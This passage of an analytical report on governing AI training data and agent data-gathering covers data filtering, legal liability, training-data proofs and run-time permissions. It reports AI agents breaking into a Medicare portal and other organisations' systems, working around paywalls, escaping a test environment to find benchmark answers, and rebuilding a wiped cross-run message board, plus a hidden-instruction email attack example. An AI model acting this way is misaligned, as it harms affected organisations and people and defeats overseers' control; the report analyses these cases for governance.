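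Experiments with biological models give some support to the idea. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's performance on such viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later recovered part of the ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out. This supports the claim that the ability depends on the data, but also shows that anyone who obtains the data can restore some of the ability.

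The UK government's AI Security Institute reaches a similar conclusion about protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). It found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. This result is less favourable than the one for language models in "Deep Ignorance", and it matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason a model is safe to release openly. It also strengthens the case for restricting the data itself, since filtering does little good if anyone can download the missing data for free.

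Restrictions can hinder medicine. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once people have recognised an outbreak, but open data may help them recognise it in the first place.

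Some experts also doubt that the restrictions would achieve much, because methods for designing biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves, since genetic sequences alone are a poor guide. Yet several models already predict some aspects of viral behaviour from sequences alone. If models get good enough at this, the levels will need revision.

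Graded access also does more to restrict who has a capability than to prevent its development. A government or company that holds a restricted dataset can still train a model on it, and outsiders may be unable to judge what that model can do.

### Why generality makes withholding harder

Withholding data works only if the system has no other way to learn the same thing, and a more general system has more ways. The simplest is to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave each model the questions with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, treats this as a general limit on safeguards that work through training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of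 dangerous topics, and it made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little when a search engine can find the information, because a person could find it too. This is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for an agent that can find many papers, understand all of them and notice which ones disagree. Blocking the agent's access to the web may not be enough either, since Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment and found the answers to a benchmark online.

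A capable system may also work out the missing knowledge from what it already knows. The CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, argues that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, because both depend on the same competence. Rathi and Radford's models didn't reconstruct medicine from biology, but models that small can't reconstruct much, so their result is weak evidence about a system that could do original research. To keep the dangerous part of a science from an AGI, a developer might have to withhold most of that science, which would leave the system unable to do what people wanted from it.

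Synthetic data could also give a system abilities that its developer tried to withhold. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a system without a dangerous ability couldn't write training data that conferred it, so the main risk comes from systems outside the rules. They also warn about unrestricted versions of a model within the developer's own company. Safety training usually comes late, so an earlier version of the same model may write dangerous material freely. In the hospital example, the developer could filter pathogen research out of the successor's training data, then add synthetic cases written by a research system that had read all of that research. The filter would have to cover those cases too, and subliminal learning suggests that checking their text might not always be enough.

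Withholding data probably won't stop a system from learning any skill that it can practise. Reinforcement learning can make a system better at hacking without anyone describing the technique, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Most claims about a living virus are harder to check because someone has to run an experiment. Withholding biological measurements should therefore stay effective for longer than withholding hacking data, at least until AI systems can run laboratories on their own.

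Finally, better learners need fewer examples. Suppose a training set contains 10 million documents on a forbidden subject and the filter catches 99.9% of them. The remaining 10,000 are too few for a model that needs 100,000 to learn the subject, but more than enough for one that needs 1,000. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, but they warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn from the few documents the filter misses or from a handful of examples supplied by a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, a small number compared with Kimi K3's nearly 3 trillion.

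### What delay is worth

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that withholding data is worthwhile. Most safeguards can be beaten eventually. If withholding makes a dangerous ability slower or more expensive to acquire, fewer people will acquire it, and others will have more time to prepare.

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their own models took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing required would deter almost nobody. Good data is harder to get. The harmless biology dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost its creators over $200,000, and a dangerous equivalent would probably need rarer expertise. The need for such data would stop many individuals and small groups, though not a government. It would stop fewer people each year if general AI systems became able to assemble the dataset themselves.

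The delay from withholding data can range from weeks to years. If the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months, a leading model with a seven-thousandth of today's compute would be more than six years old. Filtering as effective as Rathi and Radford's would therefore put a new model's medical knowledge more than six years behind, while the weaker method of removing whole documents would put it about two and a half years behind. The delay was much shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's training added 57 points to the hacking score within a few months, so the 9.5 points it gave up amounted to a few weeks of progress at that pace.

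Delay also depends on what other developers do. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model was better at exploiting flaws than the released version of K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could have used DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot justifies the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help people who defend old software. On that reasoning, withholding is meant to keep open models from becoming better at hacking than any existing model, a modest goal that K3.1 Pro seems to have met.

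Withholding data is more useful for models that stay on the developer's own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a general model without a sensitive subject and connect it to a library on that subject only for verified users. A hospital specialist could then get answers about dangerous infections that an anonymous user could not. The model's ability to learn from what it reads defeats filtering in an open model, but it is useful here because the provider controls the library. The provider would have to block other sources for unverified users.

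Rathi and Radford add that a system lacking knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length before it could help with anything dangerous, which would give monitoring software much more to detect. Filtering could therefore be valuable even for a system that could work out the missing knowledge, provided that the developer can read its reasoning and that the reasoning is honest.

In biology, the time gained by withholding data is most useful if governments spend it strengthening controls that work even when a model can produce dangerous information. If a system designs something dangerous, someone still has to make it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats biological data governance as one part of prevention, alongside laboratory regulation and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

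## Responsibility, ownership and jurisdiction when systems gather and exchange data

A duty to trace, erase or withhold data protects people only if some person or company has to carry it out. Under the law, that party is usually whoever made certain decisions, and it is harder to identify when an AI agent made many of them.

### Controllers, processors, providers and deployers

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. A hospital that hires a payroll company is the controller of its staff records, and the payroll company is its processor. If the payroll company uses the records for its own purposes, such as marketing loans to nurses, it becomes a controller for that use. Organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers.

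The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model and releases it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. If a hospital answers patients' questions with another company's chatbot, the hospital is the deployer and controller, and the chatbot company is the provider and normally the hospital's processor.

The law reserves these roles for people and organisations, so an agent can't hold any of them. Some person or organisation must still count as deciding "why and how" when the agent picks the source and the method. EDPB guidance lets a controller leave technical choices, such as which software to use, to a processor, but the controller has to make the essential choices itself, including which data to process, about whom and for how long. An agent told to find more cases of a rare disease makes several of those essential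 choices.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the definition of a controller broadly, however. In 2018 it ruled on notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took about people they visited door to door. The court held the religious community jointly responsible with its members because the community organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it hadn't seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

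A company that sends out a data-gathering agent does more than that community did, since it sets the goal, pays for the computers and keeps the results. The definition of a controller therefore extends fairly well to companies that use agents. Carrying out a controller's duties is harder, because the company may not know what its agent collected until long afterwards.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research Australia's spending on medicines. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

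| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
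| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 98 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, accepts that the company hadn't intended the agent's actions, but holds it responsible for telling the government once it knew. OpenAI took 30 days to do so, then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later.

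The prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the incident, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were suited to handling malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident.

### What existing law could reach

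Privacy law had little to apply to. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials didn't believe the agent had accessed any personal information. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, which don't describe identifiable people.

Even if the agent had copied patients' files, data-breach laws in Australia and the EU would have placed the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that held the data. That organisation didn't know about the breach, but the company responsible for the intrusion did.

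Laws written for AI can also miss such cases. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which mostly means those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' other intrusions in 2026, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). These included an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company could have sued but chose not to.

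Criminal law has a different problem, because Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a prosecutor to prove intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent can have neither, because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would have to attribute the intention or knowledge to whoever deployed the agent, which would be very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what it did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who wants OpenAI prosecuted, argues in the same article that the company could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. If he is right, that is good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but it doesn't prove intention.

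Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). When reporters asked him on 10 November whether the company had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

The same day, his government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. None of this is in force. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but on reporting they only ask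 officials to consider a requirement.

### Whether an agent is only an instrument

One response to these cases is to treat an agent as a tool whose operator is responsible for what it does. In *capability is not culpability*, the blogger outsideshot argues that a principal should be liable for whatever an agent does within the scope of its task. On this view, the most important fact about an incident is what the model was instructed to do and not to do. Outsideshot criticises OpenAI for keeping those instructions private.

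The instrument view has some support from courts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the instrument view, companies also have no reason to make their agents more autonomous to escape blame.

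Its weak point is the word "scope". Researching medical spending was within the agent's task, but nobody had approved breaking into a portal to do it. Courts face a similar problem with employees. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company and not doing its business. The Medicare agent looks more like an overzealous employee, since it was trying to finish its assigned task. But the comparison is limited, because this kind of employer liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which an agent legally can't do.

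The opposing view is that autonomous agents leave a gap in responsibility. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo observes that the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face would have been a crime if a person had carried it out or if anyone at OpenAI had intended it, but neither was true. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agent was responsible.

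The gap exists in criminal law but is much smaller in data-protection law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a regulator can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, but needn't identify which person in the company was at fault. A regulator could therefore fine a company for sending out an agent without adequate limits. Negligence should also become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. OpenAI had co-written a paper predicting this kind of behaviour, according to seldo, so it would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable.

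Australia may narrow the criminal gap with a "failure to prevent" offence, which the review suggested. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. The UK has used this approach to corporate bribery since 2011. It punishes provable carelessness, so it can apply even when nobody intended the harm. With a more general system, it would be difficult to decide which steps were reasonable against behaviour that no earlier system had shown.

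### When different parties build and run the system

OpenAI built the Medicare agent, ran it and set its task, so there was only one company to blame. Blame is harder to assign in other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

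In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards used for public models switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Treating the agent strictly as an instrument would put the blame on whoever ran the test. That seems mostly fair in the institute's case, since it chose the task and the connection. But the developer usually knows more about how its model tends to behave, and the company that builds a test may be the only one able to spot a faulty setting. If such an agent collected personal data, a regulator might have to treat several organisations as joint controllers. Those organisations would be wise to agree beforehand who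 checks the connection and who notifies the victims.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

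Getting around a fee breaks the terms on which an owner offers data, even if nobody is harmed. The owner may never find out, because the request can look like an ordinary visit. Enforcement then depends on the developer searching its own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four hacking incidents. That incident happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant.

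### Data that passes between agents

When one company's agent gives personal data to another's, each company is accountable for its own part in the exchange. The sender needs a lawful reason to disclose the data, and the recipient needs one to keep it. The agents may also be able to make a binding agreement about the data, since nearly all US states have adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract for its users even if no person reviewed the terms.

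Transfers inside a single company are easier to attribute but also easier to overlook. If a medical research agent passes patients' files to an agent that writes advertisements, the data stays with the same controller but is now used for a different purpose.

To review a transfer, a person would need a log entry that records at least:

- which agents took part, in which versions, and for which organisations;
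- what data passed between them, where it came from and what terms applied to it;
- what task the sender was performing and which permission allowed the transfer;
- when the transfer happened and in which countries the data was before and after;
- what the recipient did with the data;
- which person approved the standing instructions that both agents were following.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want a named person behind every consequential decision, including the instructions that agents carry out. They would also record who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. They warn that a record alone makes someone answerable but not accountable, because accountability requires that person's explanation to have consequences.

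Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between the model's output, the agent's decision and the action. Logging these as separate steps would also help a reviewer tell whether an agent mistook a private file for a public one or recognized that it was private and sent it anyway.

People couldn't read most of these entries. Anthropic's main internal platform had 30,000 agents in August. If each made one transfer an hour, they would add 720,000 entries a day. A reviewer who checked one a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so checking them all would take 1,500 people. Software would have to pick out suspicious transfers, and people would examine those and a random sample.

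A log also covers only the channels that the developer knows about. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests resuming. A readable exchange in a place where nobody is looking, as happened here, causes much the same problem as the exchanges in unreadable formats that Hatta worries about.

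### Who owns data that a machine makes

Hatta asks whether data created by a self-improving system belongs to its developers, to the system itself or to the sources it learned from. Current law fairly clearly rules out the system as an owner. A US appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Courts in the United States and Britain have also refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent. A person who uses AI can still be an author or inventor if they contribute enough themselves, but writing a short prompt and accepting the result usually doesn't qualify.

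This doesn't make the developer the owner by default. A synthetic patient case that no person wrote may have no copyright at all, although British law has since 1988 given copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. The EU also gives a separate right to those who invest in building databases, but its Court of Justice decided in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating new data. A company that gathers a thousand real cases could therefore have a stronger claim to this right than one that uses a model to generate a million.

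Developers fill the gap with contracts and secrecy. OpenAI's terms of use have given users whatever rights the company holds in its models' output, but forbidden them to use that output to develop competing models. Such terms bind only the customers who accepted them, not other people who find the output online. Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author, so it can protect synthetic data for as long as the developer keeps it confidential, which gives developers another reason to resist disclosure.

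People whose data trained the model rarely own what it produces. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and a patient's diagnosis isn't her property. But copyright holders can object if an output reproduces their work, and a supplier can reserve rights over derived data in its licence. Hatta suggests borrowing from "copyleft" software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms. The idea is attractive for data that goes through many generations of models, but copyleft depends on copyright. If the first synthetic dataset isn't protected by copyright, later users have to follow the terms only if they signed a contract.

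Ownership plays a limited role in data governance. The GDPR's duties don't depend on it, so they bind a controller even if nobody owns the data. Ownership rules mostly determine who can profit from machine-made data and who can sue if someone copies it.

### Copies in several countries

A company may send personal data out of the EU if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, or if there are other safeguards, such as approved contract terms. These rules are designed for one organisation exporting data to another. They may not cover an agent that reads a public web page in Germany from a server in Texas, because the Court of Justice decided in 2003 that posting information on a website isn't in itself an international transfer.

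A system that keeps learning would make the rules even harder to apply. Suppose copies in Munich and Singapore regularly exchange updates to their parameters. If the Munich copy has learned from a patient's data, the next update it sends to Singapore might or might not contain recoverable information about her. Sending the update would be a transfer of personal data only if someone could extract her details from it, and the company would have to test for that each time.

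Hatta also fears that systems will migrate to countries with lenient rules. The GDPR partly addresses this, because it applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, wherever their servers are. But fines against such companies can be hard to collect. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company with no office in Europe, €30.5 million for building a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. Earlier European fines hadn't changed the company's behaviour, and the Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable.

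So the current problem is mainly with companies that operate from abroad, and it does not depend on AI that can move itself. A lenient country attracts companies that have no customers, staff or assets in stricter countries, but most leading developers do have them there. The Australian review recommends encouraging these developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them.

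### Whether data centres still anchor enforcement

Every copy of a system runs on a physical computer in some country and depends on someone to supply electricity. This gives governments strong leverage over the training of leading models, which requires large data centres. After the Medicare breach, Australian senator Mehreen Faruqi tried to use that leverage by calling for a halt to new data centres until Australia had suitable AI regulation.

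Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Rounded to four bits each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 11 H200 chips, or two standard servers. The system would need somewhat more hardware to do useful work, but still too little for a government to spot easily. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, so thousands of separate operators may run copies. Each is responsible for the data its copy gathers, and a regulator would have to find them one by one.

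A system might also have no operator, which would leave nobody bound by a controller's duties. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability doesn't cover agents without an owner. That could happen if a company went bankrupt while its agents were still running on prepaid servers, or if a system copied itself somewhere without permission.

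The hosting company would still exist. EU law protects a host from liability for what customers store only until the host learns that it is illegal, after which the host has to act. If an abandoned agent was collecting medical data on a rented server, a regulator could tell the host and expect it to shut the server down. If the agent was running on hijacked computers, the police would have to step in. They have some experience with this. In 2021, authorities from eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a criminal program that had infected computers around the world. Such operations can stop the processing, but they don't compensate anyone or establish what happened to the data. They also depend on cooperation from the countries where the servers are, which a lenient country might refuse.

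### The hospital records abroad

Suppose the hospitals are French, the developer is American, and the agents copied patient registries in Germany and Japan. Under the GDPR, the developer is the controller of the registry data because it told the agents to fill the gap in its collection. It would normally have to tell the German patients within about a month of obtaining their data. It can't do that if, like OpenAI, it takes 54 days to discover what its agents did.

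The developer could argue that the GDPR doesn't cover its copying of the German registry. That might be right if the developer has no European office and the copying counts as neither offering the patients a service nor monitoring them. Selling the successor in Europe would weaken that argument and give regulators something to restrict. The Japanese patients' protection would depend on Japan's law and on how willing its regulator was to pursue a company overseas.

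Suppose the research system gives 50,000 of the synthetic cases to a Canadian university's agent in return for genetic data, and no employee of either institution reads the exchange. Both institutions are still accountable for it, and it may have formed a contract that binds them. The licence forbids the developer from passing on the hospitals' records, but it doesn't mention synthetic cases, so the hospitals would have to argue that the cases amount to the records in another form. The hospitals probably couldn't claim copyright in the cases either, because no person wrote them.

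The hospitals could have avoided most of this uncertainty when they wrote the licence. It could have covered anything derived from the records, required the developer to log every transfer between agents, and named a person at the developer who approved the agents' instructions. It could also have required a company with assets in France to guarantee the developer's obligations, so that a French court would have something to seize.

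## Proposed remedies and what each could achieve

A stricter licence would have given the hospitals better terms, but they would still have had to rely on the developer's account of what it trained on. Some researchers have proposed ways to verify such accounts. Other proposals would restrict a system while it runs, or give the people behind the data more say. The proposals differ mainly in which of the six assumptions behind present frameworks they would repair.

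### Proof of training data

A proof of training data is a protocol by which a developer convinces an outside party, the verifier, that a particular dataset produced a particular model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea. The verifier could simply repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. Their protocol costs much less:

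1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge, for every item in the dataset. It combines the hashes into a seed, a number that fixes both the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it will see the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
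4. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data and confirms that the starting parameters and the data order follow from it.
5. The verifier runs quick tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints.
6. The verifier repeats the training for a few segments, especially suspicious ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed stops a developer from training on one dataset and later declaring a made-up, harmless one. If the developer changed one character of the declared data, the seed would give a completely different training order, and the checkpoints wouldn't match it.

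The quick tests rely on a side effect of training, which is that a model briefly gets better at predicting exactly what it has just read. For an item d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen items − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.2, while the loss on a declared document drops from 3.2 to 2.9 at the checkpoint just after the model was supposedly trained on it. M rises from 0 to 0.3, which suggests the model was trained on the document at that point. In experiments with GPT-2 and open models of up to 1 billion parameters, M averaged over a segment's data usually peaked at the right checkpoint, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any repeated training.

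A dishonest developer could try to get around this by joining the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide the data used early in the second run. But the parameters jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of the data from before the join. Made-up checkpoints can smooth the jump, but they fail the memory tests because no training produced them. The tests also catch developers who overstate how much data they used.

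Undeclared additions are harder to find, because a verifier can't test the model's memory of documents that the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of the training exposes additions that make up as little as 5% of its data, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. In the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments, a verifier that repeated two at random would have a 76% chance of catching a developer that cheated in nine of them, but only an 11% chance if it cheated in one. A large addition to one segment moves the parameters unusually far, so the verifier can see which segment to repeat, but a modest addition may not move them enough to stand out. Choi and colleagues therefore accept that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or small amounts of planted text.

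For the hospitals, such a proof could confirm that the developer had trained the successor largely on the declared synthetic cases, though it might miss a few hundred real files. It would restore the assumption that training data is a bounded set the developer can describe, and a verifier could check the description instead of trusting it. It wouldn't show where the declared cases came from. The verifier would also see the developer's data, code and parameters. A company like xAI, which sued to avoid publishing a summary, would presumably resist that.

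### Data that doesn't exist before training

The protocol's first step requires a finished dataset. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts depends on its parameters at that moment, so the developer can't compute a seed from attempts the model hasn't made yet. Choi and colleagues (2023) said their protocol didn't apply to this kind of training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise conclude that data a model generates during training is incompatible with a randomised order. Without that order, the verifier loses the main defence against data invented to fit the result.

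This gap doesn't affect all machine-made data. The hospitals' developer had a complete file of synthetic cases before it trained the successor, so the protocol would work there. It can also handle a system that learns in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but not one that adjusts its parameters after every conversation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could examine how the model generated the data. The developer could hand over the program that produced the data, and the verifier could check the data's statistical patterns or have another AI model inspect it. But someone could have designed the program to produce misleading data, so the verifier might also need to audit the program and its inputs. For a long line of models, such an audit would again face the problem of incomplete records.

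A log of the model's attempts would help. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter the log later without detection. Such a log can't prove that its entries were true when they were written. Auditors can also examine the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with an earlier version to find out whether the developer trained it on particular tasks. The evidence is weak for tasks that the earlier version already did well. If a more capable model does most tasks well from the start, this kind of audit may find less.

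### Cheaper and more private proofs

Later work has fixed some of the protocol's weaknesses. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update as it happens, with a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. The software then replays about 1% of the updates. If it picks them independently, it will catch at least one of k undeclared updates with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>, which is 63% for 100 updates and over 99% for 500. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method reliably found undeclared additions that the earlier memory tests missed. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

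The method also lets an outsider ask whether the developer used a particular document, much like what Shen and colleagues call "membership access". Because it records data batch by batch, it might suit reinforcement learning better than a protocol that needs the whole dataset in advance, but Liu and Sharma tested it on pretraining. It also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised checking program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, the first use they suggest, but it's a weak basis for policing a rich company or a state. Kimi K3 is also more than a thousand times larger than the biggest model they tested.

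A zero-knowledge proof could protect the developer's secrets, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take six months. *zkLLMPoT* therefore proves how well a finished model scores on a test, which is easier. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. However, such a proof certifies only what the model can do and provides almost no information about the data it was trained on.

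*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what a data regulator needs. It ties a proof of each fine-tuning step to a list of data sources and to rules about which examples are eligible. A hospital could then learn that every example came from an approved source, if the list was accurate.

Agents that consult outside sources cause a further problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation that depends on an outside source, such as the web or a human judge. They can if the source cryptographically signs each answer, but few websites sign their contents. If a patient registry signed the data it supplied, for example, the developer could later prove that it had used genuine registry data without revealing any patient's details.

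None of these methods is ready for the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof of training as still needing research and development. It gives the same rating to a proposed tamper-proof processor that would sit beside AI chips and record hashes of the training data.

### Permission at the moment of action

A proof of training data covers what a model learned, but an agent can copy a registry without any training taking place. Darapaneni and colleagues would control this while the system runs. They define an agent's authority as

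Authority = DataAccess + InferenceRights + ToolRights + ActionRights

where the plus signs combine sets of permissions. The hospitals' research system might have permission to read kidney files, estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure, run statistical software and save a draft. It wouldn't have permission to estimate the risk for her brother, open a web browser or send anything outside the company. Its agents could have copied the foreign registries only if someone had granted them the download tool and approved that kind of copying.

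Separate permissions help because a failure often starts in one place and does harm in another. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for an agent to email patient files to a stranger. The agent may be allowed to read both the page and the files, so a check on data access would miss the attack, but a separate check on sending email would stop the leak. Darapaneni and colleagues propose combining these checks with their log from source data to consequence, a budget for each agent and a breaker that halts it. They acknowledge that no standard yet defines such a system.

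Inference rights are the weak part. Software can refuse an agent's request for a file or a tool call, but a model draws an inference during its own processing, without making a request. The developer can stop it from storing, sending or acting on the result, but this only limits use. To prevent the inference itself, the developer would have to keep the system from seeing the combination of facts that makes it possible.

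Even so, run-time permissions restore more of the six assumptions than any technical proof does. People would decide what a system may collect instead of selecting each item. The developer could state a purpose for each task even if the model had none, and the log would record sources as the agent used them.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty measures for governing models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial service. This means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that it works well as regulation. A second rater reassessed seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

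Ansari rates the measures much lower when someone is trying to defeat them, and rates none as adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls in the surrounding platform can survive. The analysis considers the developer, the company deploying the model, its users and anyone who modifies it as possible adversaries. It doesn't consider the model itself as one, and this omission matters for AGI. For example, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of the company wiping it, although no person was trying to get around the controls.

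### Constraints built into the system

Hatta doubts that outside regulation can constrain a self-improving system and recommends building governance principles into its architecture. This could mean either putting rules in the software around a model, such as a downloader that refuses blocked sites, or training the model itself to respect privacy.

A rule enforced by software can work whatever the model's goals, provided the system can't rewrite the software or find another route. It therefore depends on ordinary computer security holding against an unusually capable system. This approach also works only for rules precise enough to program, which include "don't open this site" but not "don't collect more than you need."

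Training the model to respect privacy would cover such judgements, but relying on it alone assumes that alignment is solved. The heads of the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

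Imperfect privacy training still helps because a model that usually respects privacy leaves fewer violations for other controls to catch. But scale limits how far anyone can rely on it. If agents faced a privacy rule a billion times a month and obeyed it 99.9% of the time, they would break it a million times a month. A self-improving system that got better at evading external constraints might also get better at evading internal ones. A successor trained from scratch would not automatically inherit the privacy training, so its developer would have to repeat it and test whether it had worked.

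### Monitoring, adaptive rules and wider participation

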